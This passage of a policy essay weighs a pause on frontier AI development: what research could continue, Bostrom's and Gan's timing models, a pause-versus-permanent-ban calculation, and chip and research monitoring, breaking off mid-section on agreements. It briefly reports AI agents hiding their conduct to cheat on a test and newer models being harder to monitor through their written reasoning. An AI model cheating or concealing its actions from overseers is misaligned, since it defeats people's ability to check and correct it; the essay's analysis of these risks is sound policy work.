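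Some supporters of a halt argue that they don't need to offer a plan, because people whose house is on fire put out the fire before deciding whether to go on living there. That is a fair argument for an emergency stop, but it holds only if stopping now would not make a takeover more likely, and Patel claimed that it would. The argument also supports a ban at least as well as a pause, since it gives no reason to start again.

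### Which work could continue?

Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a pause would buy time to work out how to build and use AI safely and to get the right regulations in place. Whether a pause would do this depends on what it forbids. In the table, a pause means a halt on large training runs that leaves existing models in use.

| Use of the time | What it needs | Effect of the halt |
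|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, which is working out how a network produces its outputs | The weights of existing models | Possible |
| Better tests of existing models | The models, and compute to run them | Possible, with compute that training would have used |
| New ways of training models to be aligned | Training runs, some of them small | Possible on small models, doubtful on the largest |
| Checking whether alignment methods work on stronger models | Stronger models | Impossible |
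| Protecting weights and research secrets | Security staff and equipment | Possible |
| New laws and a regulator | Legislators and officials | Possible, with less risk that the technology outruns them |
| Public deliberation | Time and good information | Possible, though people may feel less urgency |

It is unclear whether alignment training could continue during a pause. Developers usually correct a fault in a model by training it further, which changes its weights. Under the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, a cautious lawyer might conclude that retraining a frontier model to make it more honest counts as developing one. Legislators could avoid this problem by exempting work that does not raise a model's general abilities.

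That exemption would be hard to police. Belrose argued that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable. One of her examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models both better behaved and more useful. She expected governments to require approval for safety research during a pause, in case it also advanced capabilities, and she thought this would slow the research substantially. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is more open to this objection than a limit on compute alone, because it also forbids research that brings superintelligence closer.

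If courts read the precursor ban in the same bill broadly, it could damage safety research more than the pause would, because researchers would lose the systems they most need to study.

Companies can improve their security without building new models. Paul Christiano, who heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets, Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano argues that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and that the companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Pausing algorithmic progress would also limit the overhang, because a halt on training runs alone lets researchers keep accumulating ideas for the next training run.

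Preparing new law doesn't always require a pause either. A critic commenting on Belrose's essay said governments should immediately monitor compute, make clear that existing laws apply to AI, and commit to building an international regime. The critic pointed out that none of these steps was a pause.

A halt on training does not require anyone to do safety research. Companies could use the freed staff and chips to sell existing products. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which a company stops its own capability research and moves those people to alignment and product work. A law could encourage a similar shift by requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety, though they would have a strong incentive to label ordinary product testing as safety work.

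### Have the models become worth studying?

Amodei asked Patel's question about the 2023 open letter and concluded that a pause made little sense at the time. He writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people build it badly. If slowing down delayed critical capabilities by even one or two years, and developers used that time for alignment, he thinks the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly.

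Amodei rejects a pause and argues instead for his three-step plan to pace AI development. But if current models are very informative, researchers could learn from them during a pause too. Pacing has the advantage of also giving researchers somewhat stronger models to study along the way.

*We're Not Ready* (2023), by contrast, argued for a pause partly on the ground that people could already learn "a huge amount" about alignment by studying the best models of the day. Amodei may still be right that the most worrying behaviour had not yet appeared. Researchers can't easily test a fix for elaborate cheating on a model that is incapable of it.

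Belrose also opposed a pause in 2023 because she thought it would hinder research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they need to see how it behaves, correct it and try again. A pause would disrupt this process by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She expected researchers to rely instead on plausible speculation that no experiment could refute.

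Belrose cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence. Alignment researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. Belrose thought this work had achieved very little and had spread some misleading ideas.

The years before GPT-3 are a poor guide to a pause in 2026, because researchers then lacked a capable model and would now have several. Amodei's claim about bacteria, if correct, explains both why the early work went badly and why work during a pause could go better.

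The behaviour of recent models has also weakened the case for her view that little was left to fix. She argued in 2023 that training would almost surely make a secret plan to harm people less likely, because the training software adjusts every part of the network and such a plan would not earn better ratings. Yet some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide what they had done. They did this to cheat on a test, which is far less serious than plotting to kill people, but it shows that a model can come out of training with a tendency to hide its conduct.

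Her argument about feedback still applies to stronger models that do not exist yet. A method that stops a 2026 model from cheating may fail on a system that can detect exactly when people are watching. During a pause, researchers could improve the method but could not test it on such a system. How soon this limit would matter depends on how long researchers can keep learning from current models. Amodei's gold mine would probably last through a one-year pause, but it seems much less likely to last through the decades that *We're Not Ready* considered plausible.

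### Would a year or two be enough?

In 2025, a sceptic and a supporter of a pause argued online about how much a short one would achieve. The sceptic put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 4%, and doubted that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. The supporter's estimate was only slightly higher, at about 6%. But the supporter also saw a 30% chance that, if people built transformative AI, it would seize a large share of power against its developers' intentions. The supporter thought a well-timed two-year pause would cut that chance to 15%, or perhaps 20%.

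The sceptic's main reason resembled Belrose's but concerned the wider world as well as the laboratory. The sceptic argued that effective safety research depends on a loop in which people develop a system, use it across the economy, see what goes wrong and improve it, and that a pause would interrupt this loop, so researchers would not get much done.

The supporter replied by describing a narrower pause. It would start roughly when AI could automate all the work relevant to safety, and it would stop only improvements in general ability. Companies could still find new uses for their systems and perhaps make them cheaper and faster. Much of the feedback from deployment would therefore continue, though all about systems of roughly the same ability.

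The supporter also thought that fast progress would break the loop anyway. AI might go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in less than a year, and possibly in four months. People would have very little time to see how one generation behaved in use before the next arrived. Under the proposal, developers would therefore slow down only as much as necessary to keep at least two and a half years between those two levels. If progress was already that slow, they would not slow down at all.

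This condition removes much of the disagreement. The sceptic seems to have thought very fast progress unlikely, and someone with that view can accept the proposal while expecting it never to take effect.

The supporter estimated the benefit by comparing how much alignment work people could do with and without a pause. Without one, they might have a few months after AI automates research before they have to hand alignment over to AI systems, with perhaps 7% of the effort going to alignment. A two-year pause might give them about ten times as long and raise that share to 70%.

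Multiplying these factors gives about a hundred times as much alignment work. To halve the risk, each tenfold increase in work would have to cut it by about 29%, or by about 18% to reduce the risk by a third. Neither figure is implausibly high, but nobody has measured the actual effect, and it could be close to zero if alignment depends on an idea that nobody has had. The 70% is also optimistic unless somebody makes companies redirect their staff and chips.

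In a separate discussion, one participant was more hopeful about a shorter pause. He or she guessed, with very low confidence, that the risk would be 20% after a well-run year devoted to safety, compared with 40% after a token effort. Two years with half of a company's researchers and compute devoted to safety would count as such a year. Another participant saw a serious chance that alignment would need 10 to 30 years of difficult conceptual work, which AI assistance might reduce to 3 to 10 years. The first participant thought there was about a 5% chance that such a long pause was necessary, but said that even a 50% chance would not change the strategy much, because a one-year pause is far easier to obtain than a 20-year one.

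All these figures are guesses, and people who already favour a pause supplied the larger reductions. The Hugging Face attack, which came from a test, has since shown that developers can discover serious misalignment without a public release. Amodei's report that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer also makes the supporter's scenario of very fast progress more credible than it was in 2025.

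Public use of a model provides feedback that private tests do not. In December 2026, Patel supported Amodei's proposal that companies wait perhaps 60 days before using a new model to train its successor. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reports that Patel wants the waiting period to start only once the public has the model. He argues that a company that does not trust a model enough to release it should certainly not let it build the next one. A pause could apply the same idea. Companies often have finished models that they have not released, and they could use the pause to learn how those models behave with more users.

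### Why the timing matters

The closer AI comes to automating AI research, the more a year of safety work can produce. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and AI assistance doubles their output now but will increase it tenfold just before full automation. A one-year pause today would produce the equivalent of 200 researcher-years of unaided work, compared with 1,000 for the same pause just before full automation. In the later pause, researchers would also be working on models more like the ones people are worried about.

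Waiting for the best moment to pause is dangerous because progress may speed up abruptly after it. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* quotes Christiano's view that the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than people have made since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. That would be roughly 18 times the earlier pace, so a pause that began one month late would miss the equivalent of a year and a half of ordinary progress.

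Christiano's forecast for full automation ranges from several months to several years, so nobody can time a pause for the month before it. In November, he told Patel that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano as wanting a pause until both security and alignment are ready for companies to push forward. If Christiano is right, a pause now would come close to the time Patel had asked for in September.

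Other forecasters would call a pause in 2027 premature. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, researchers who spent 2027 studying today's models would probably have to repeat much of their work on quite different ones.

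Pausing too early also has a political drawback. Patel worried in 2023 that a moratorium on systems that were not yet dangerous would look like crying wolf. A similar worry appears in the subtitle of the published debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Amodei thinks a slowdown would instead give the public more time to deliberate. Both could be true, since people need time to discuss AI but usually start only when it affects them.

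One reason to study models sooner is that developers rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and *AI 185 Preference Cascade* warns that this may not work for much longer. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model in September, was substantially harder to monitor this way than its predecessor. More capable models might therefore be better subjects for alignment research but harder to learn from.

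Security work, treaty talks and staffing a regulator can each take years and do not become more productive as models improve, so there is reason to start them early, with or without a pause. Alignment research has the most to gain from a later pause, if it is still possible to stop in time.

The *Plan A* scenario pauses development late, at "top-expert-dominating AI", which Rodriguez and Cox describe as like human experts but cheaper and faster. By their account, Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. Plan A uses the pause to work on alignment in several stages. If those stages fail, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely past 2040.

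## How does the cost of delay compare with the risk a pause removes?

A pause would give researchers time to make AI safer, but it would also delay the benefits that more capable AI could bring. Opponents say this delay would mean lost lives, lost growth and longer exposure to other dangers. Supporters think a catastrophe would be far worse, and that a pause makes one less likely.

### What a year of waiting costs

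Most of the deaths attributed to delay are from disease and old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), Nick Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Amodei wants to slow down even though he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and even though his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

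A one-year pause would lead to fewer than 62 million deaths, because even very good medicine would not prevent every death. A pause would still delay cures even after allowing for the time that trials and factories take. If it moved a cure from 2036 to 2037, the people the cure would have saved in 2036 would die. The scope of the pause probably affects the number of deaths more. Under PauseAI's proposal, for example, companies could keep building specialised medical systems, so some cures would arrive on time.

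Lost growth works in a similar way. Suppose advanced AI would raise economic growth from 3% a year to 10%. A one-year pause would then leave the economy about 6% smaller than it would have been without one, and the gap would remain for as long as the fast growth lasted.

AI might also reduce other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concluded that delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is large compared with all other risks combined, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively small. Carlsmith put the other risks at roughly 0.1% a year in total, so a short delay would add very little risk from them.

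The benefit of a pause depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and estimates differ widely. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and wants a pause now (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). According to Mowshowitz, Christiano sees a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if developers proceed as fast as they can. By contrast, Decker (2026, *Three Points About AI Safety*) sees "no realistic path" to AI killing everyone for at least three years. The company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. Dean Ball put the chance of a lethal takeover at about 0.01%.

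A one-year pause that cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points would save more of the people now alive than it lost, even if AI could have prevented all 62 million deaths. For someone who puts the risk at 50%, that means removing only about one-seventieth of it. On Ball's estimate, a pause could not save more lives than it lost even if it removed the risk entirely.

### How long would Bostrom wait?

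Bostrom asks which launch date would give people alive today the most expected years of life. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may help, but the patient could die in the meantime.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

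Bostrom does not advise anyone to take the 97% risk, since people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. His timing model therefore adds parameters for the initial risk of a launch and the percentage by which safety work reduces that risk each year. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year until the launch, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life.

Suppose the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts it to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and a launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so the loss is also about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, waiting one year gains five points and loses just over one. The best wait is then 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

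In symbols, let p be the initial risk, m the yearly death rate before a launch (0.025) and n the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If g is the fraction of the risk that safety work removes each year, let k = −ln(1 − g). The best wait in years is

t = (1/k) × ln[p(m + k) / (m − n)],

or zero if that is negative. The table shows some of the waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports.

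| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
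| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A long wait makes the most sense when the risk is high and safety research is slow but still makes progress. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait for very little reduction in risk.

Some of these answers change a great deal when Bostrom adds realistic assumptions about how people value their lives. One is a discount rate, which makes a year of life count for less the further off it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest risk worth taking then drops from 97% to 44%. If risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the discount rate changes the best policy from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If Bostrom also assumes that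 life after a launch is twice as good, the best policy is again to launch immediately. So the model offers little guidance if safety research is slow. If research is faster and risk falls by half each year from 50%, the best wait stays between three and four years under all of these assumptions.

The 2.5% death rate also overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom keeps it constant, but most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a current rate of about 0.75%. At that rate, the first year of waiting in the example with a 20% risk would lose 0.6 points instead of two, and would still gain two. The best wait would be several years instead of eight months.

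### His case for a short pause, late

Bostrom supports short safety pauses late in AI development. He expects safety research to be slow until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. He doesn't define AGI precisely, but he means systems close to the ones people fear. Once such systems exist, researchers could study them directly and use them in their work, so he expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns.

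In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after AGI becomes available and 25% a year for the next year, so almost half of the risk is gone after 16 months. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. If AGI were available today and the rate during those five years were 5%, the best pause before launching it would be about four months for an initial risk of 5%, 16 months for a risk of 20% or 50%, and a little over six years for a risk of 80%.

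Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. Reaching it quickly can mean going faster than they otherwise would. If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best policy in one scenario is to get AGI immediately, pause for 16 months, and launch almost four years ahead of schedule.

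A supporter of pausing now can accept much of this and still disagree about the right time to pause. On Christiano's forecast, a pause now would already be close to that time.

Bostrom also worries that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever making it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps thinking "not today" at the edge of the cold water. This could happen even if nobody is inconsistent, because the officials who choose the launch date may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and by then their successors may prefer the same. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, so the danger is greater when one company or international body controls the timing.

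For that reason he is most comfortable with a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium is more likely to last too long, especially if it comes from a political movement that treats the idea of superintelligence as shameful. The risk of permanence is greatest under a tightly enforced global prohibition, because development could not continue in any country. But he can imagine the United States and China agreeing to suspend large training runs for a limited time. He therefore treats permanence as a risk that varies with the design of the pause, which is a much weaker claim than saying that every pause is a ban.

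### People the timing model does not count

Bostrom's timing model counts only people who are already alive. If humanity died out in 2030, the loss in his calculation would be the remaining lives of about eight billion people, with nothing added for the generations that might have followed. He planned a second analysis that included them, but dropped it because the paper was already long.

Counting future generations makes the best wait much longer. If the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival, the yearly risk of extinction from other causes counts against waiting, but ordinary deaths do not. Replacing the 2.5% death rate with Carlsmith's 0.1%, with an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 29 years. This assumes that safety research could keep reducing the risk at that rate for three decades, which is doubtful. Bostrom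 himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they lowered the risk of extinction.

An earlier timing model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), did take humanity's future into account and reached a less cautious result. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even larger risks. Binder also drew the worrying conclusion that better safety techniques might not always reduce the total risk, since selfish developers could respond by launching sooner.

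In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores what most people want. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper does not mention consent.

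People alive today also have different stakes in the timing. An 85-year-old could die during a five-year delay and miss everything that superintelligence might offer, while a healthy 20-year-old would probably still be alive to benefit. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many policymakers do, favours an earlier launch because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. But that would be a reason to ask them what they want, since many would care about what happens to their grandchildren, as he acknowledges.

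Häggström fears that politicians will read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a recommendation to rush. Bostrom denies that the paper supports any particular policy. In the comments on it, he says he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", only that it may be one part of a more plausible view. His reply is reasonable as a defence of the mathematics. But he presents the surgery analogy without that qualification, and it suggests that everyone with a stake in the decision is already alive, as the patient is.

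### What if safety research is less productive than people hope?

Nobody knows how quickly research makes AI safer. Bostrom assumes a rate, while the economist Li Gan's model centers on that uncertainty (Gan 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*).

Gan imagines a company that has just automated software engineering. At full speed, the company would need 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI along the way. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project. Gan compares this with pausing capability research for a while, putting all the company's compute into safety, and then following the original development schedule.

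This works better than one might expect because the company's compute quadruples every year. If it starts a year late, it can repeat the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Over five years, customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from the company's AI services. The loss comes early, and they get nothing from those services in the first two years.

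The 8% relies on an estimate of how much safety research achieves, and that estimate is fitted to other people's guesses, so the 8% is not a forecast. Gan wants a policy that keeps the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling and delays development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. If research were only half as productive as estimated, no policy could meet both limits, and the government would have to let the company take more risk or impose a longer delay.

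Gan also distinguishes the danger of training stronger models from the danger of running existing ones. A pause on development stops the first while it lasts, but every extra month of running a deployed model adds to the second.

### How likely would a permanent halt have to be?

The simple model below includes the chance that a pause never ends, which Bostrom's and Gan's timing models leave out. It is only an illustration, and none of the works discussed here contains it.

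Give a world with safe superintelligence a score of 1 and a catastrophe a score of 0. A world that never builds superintelligence scores s, somewhere in between. The other quantities are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r0 | Risk of catastrophe if development continues | 0.2 |
| r1 | Risk of catastrophe if development resumes after a pause | 0.1 |
| c | Cost of the delay, on the same scale | 0.02 |
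| s | Score of a world that never builds superintelligence | 0.3 |
| q | Chance that the pause never ends | To be compared with the limit |

Continuing is worth 1 − r0, or 0.8. A pause that ends is worth 1 − r1 − c, or 0.88, which is 0.08 better. But a pause that never ends is worth only 0.3, which is 0.58 worse than one that ends. The pause is therefore the better choice as long as 0.58 × q is less than 0.08, which means that q must be below about 14%. In general, a pause beats continuing when

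q < (r0 − r1 − c) / (1 − r1 − c − s),

provided that the denominator is positive. If it is negative, never building superintelligence is better than resuming after the pause, so the chance of a permanent halt no longer counts against pausing.

If a world without superintelligence is as bad as a catastrophe (s = 0), the limit falls to about 9%. With either value of s, an opponent of the pause needs to show no more than a one-in-seven chance that it would become a ban. Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% for an indefinite halt is mostly above one in seven, though not every halt he counted as indefinite would be permanent.

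The example risk values are close to those in one of Bostrom's scenarios, where a 16-month pause nearly halves a 20% risk. At his death rate of 2.5% a year, the loss from a pause that long would be about 0.03 instead of 0.02, and the limit would be 12%.

The value of s is harder to choose. One way is to ask what risk of catastrophe a person would accept to avoid giving up superintelligence forever. Someone who would accept up to 70% has an s of 0.3, and a lower s means accepting more risk. Bostrom's calculations imply an s of 0.03 when people value all years equally, 0.56 with a 3% discount rate, and 0.67 if superintelligence adds only 20 years to life. If Häggström is right about the average person, s is above 0.99.

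The comparison also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Some of Bostrom's readers objected that a failed launch could leave people in lasting misery, which may be worse than death. If people considered that outcome as bad as 1,400 good years are good, s in Bostrom's undiscounted example would rise from 0.03 to 0.51, because keeping what they have would look much safer by comparison.

### Would it follow that a pause is wrong?

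People who say a pause would in practice be a ban are saying that q is close to 1. If they are right, the pause scores s, while continuing scores 1 − r0. To reject the pause, they also have to claim that a permanent halt is worse than continuing, which is false whenever s is greater than 1 − r0.

Suppose two legislators both expect a pause to be permanent, and both give a world without superintelligence a score of 0.6. One puts the risk of continuing at 10%, which gives continuing a score of 0.9, so she votes against the pause. Her colleague puts the risk at 50%, which gives continuing a score of only 0.5, so he votes for the pause even though he agrees that it is really a ban.

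The next table shows how large q can be before continuing becomes the better choice. It assumes that a pause halves the risk and that the cost of delay is 0.02.

| Risk if development continues | s = 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Under 1% | Under 1% | About 1% |
| 20% | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| 50% | 32% | 53% | Pause is better at any q |
| 90% | 81% | Pause is better at any q | Pause is better at any q |

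The argument about permanence hardly matters to someone who thinks the risk is low. At Ball's estimate of 0.01%, even a pause that ended on time would do more harm than it prevented. Patel can also reject an immediate pause without calling it a ban, because he thinks it would make an AI takeover more likely. In the model, this means r1 is higher than r0.

wolajacy makes both of the claims that the argument against a pause needs. He or she expects a pause to bring an AI winter, and also writes that never developing superintelligence would be worse than "even a moderate existential risk". That position is consistent, but someone who puts the risk at 75% could accept the forecast of an AI winter and reach the opposite conclusion.

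Some supporters of a halt would not mind if it became permanent. The blogger Scott Alexander describes a plan for a global pause that he hopes would last for decades (Alexander 2026, *Against SURA*). Researchers would use the time to work on alignment or raising human intelligence, or governments would "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. The plan makes sense only for people who think a world without superintelligence is fairly good compared with the gamble of building it soon. Telling them that their pause is really a ban would not change their minds.

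Grace supports stopping for a different reason. She considers a very long halt unlikely and thinks the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little. Gary Marcus accepts a temporary pause but opposes a permanent ban. His position would fit numbers like those in the first example, where a pause that ends scores 0.88, continuing scores 0.8 and a permanent halt scores 0.3. For someone with those numbers, whether to support a halt depends on whether it is a pause or a ban.

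In the model, every halt either ends on time or is permanent, although many would end late. A 20-year halt would be very bad for people alive today, since at Bostrom's death rate 39% of them would die before it ended. If what counts is humanity's chance of survival, the same halt would lower it by only about 2%, at Carlsmith's rate of 0.1% a year.

It also treats q as unrelated to how dangerous AI is, though the two are probably connected. If a pause never ends because researchers keep finding that the next system would probably be lethal, the world gives up a launch that might have had only a 20% chance of going well, and an s of 0.3 is better than that. If it never ends because officials keep putting off the decision after AI has become safe, the world loses nearly everything it could have gained from superintelligence. To decide whether to support a pause, legislators would therefore need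 to know how much of q comes from each cause, as well as its overall size.

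## Could a pause be enforced, and is it easier to agree than a ban?

The estimates so far assume that development stops when governments order it to. If some developers carried on in secret, a halt would delay everyone else without removing much of the risk. Enforcement also matters to the argument that a pause is really a ban, because one of its premises is that both need the same monitoring and policing while they last.

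### What inspectors would have to watch

Chips are the easiest thing to monitor. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate.)

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) relies on this concentration. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to get approval for smaller runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 leading chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect companies and universities but hardly any households.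 At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, spying and tip-offs. Inspectors would then have to check that the known chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Chips that could reliably report this themselves are still at an early stage of development, so inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. If rivals did not trust the monitoring, they could disconnect the chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but then nobody could use those chips to run existing AI either. Military data centres are especially difficult, because even a government that is complying with the pause has to convince its rivals that it is.

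The draft treaty also restricts research into better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce such a restriction.

| Target | Examples | Precedent | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Rewards for whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants | The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010 | No country has yet used the surprise inspections that the chemical weapons treaty allows |
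| Known AI companies | Automated code review, resident inspectors, monitoring of work devices | US nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 | Developers may fool the AI that reviews their code |
| Known chips | Review of large training runs for new methods | Cloud companies look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining | Works only on chips that inspectors have found |
| Spread of dangerous tools | Protecting model weights and training methods | Export controls on hacking software | Company security is unlikely to stop a determined state |

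Small experiments are the hardest to detect. About half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and the larger experiments needed to test them are easier to detect. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

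Even if a secret project invented a better method on a few hidden chips, it would need a large data centre to get much use out of it. Inspectors who reviewed the code of every large training run could catch the method there, unless the large data centre was also secret. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. They would be even more dangerous once AI could do the research, because a project with hardly any human staff would have few people who could inform on it.

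### How fast does a limit on chips wear out?

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. The cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 in a year and 412 in five years (100,000 ÷ 3⁵). Training a model at the treaty's limit takes 16 chips five years today, but five years from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in about a week.

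The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after five years | Chips needed to match a 100,000-chip run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32-fold | 3,125 |
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 412 |
| 6-fold | 7,776-fold | 13 |
| 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 1 |

Most estimates put the yearly gain near threefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several that correspond to gains of roughly 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, and Peter Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and reports a median of about tenfold, but the comparison uses little data and the paper describes the method as unreliable.

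Small training runs may have gained much less from algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), runs of 10¹⁶ operations may have gained only 20-fold over a decade in which one estimate puts the total gain at 22,000-fold. This would help inspectors somewhat, but a dangerous model would probably need far more than 10¹⁶ operations, and nobody knows how much of this advantage would remain at that scale. The paper also attributes most of the gain to two innovations, one of which is the Transformer, so future gains could also come in large steps with little warning.

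A halt that restricted research would slow the search for better methods. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the five-year gain would be less than twofold instead of 243-fold. Progress might slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas, but the restrictions would still make a long halt much easier to enforce.

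A short pause could work without limits on research. If research brings a threefold gain each year, six months of it brings only a 1.7-fold gain, so inspectors could keep watching large data centres and leave researchers alone. Peter Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A ban would therefore need quite different enforcement from a six-month pause.

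Waiting also makes a later halt harder to enforce. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to control the chips that could run it. Its developers could delete it, but they could not prove to a rival that no copy was left. Barnett considers the creation of such a model almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections can later accept them. Bostrom and others who would pause late, when alignment research is most productive, therefore risk starting the pause after it has become unenforceable.

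### Agreements have a clock

Even if inspectors can detect cheating, they have to do so in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long two rival countries would have an incentive to keep to a pause.

One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Under the pause agreement, both countries stop improving their AI, continue safety research and pay for monitoring.

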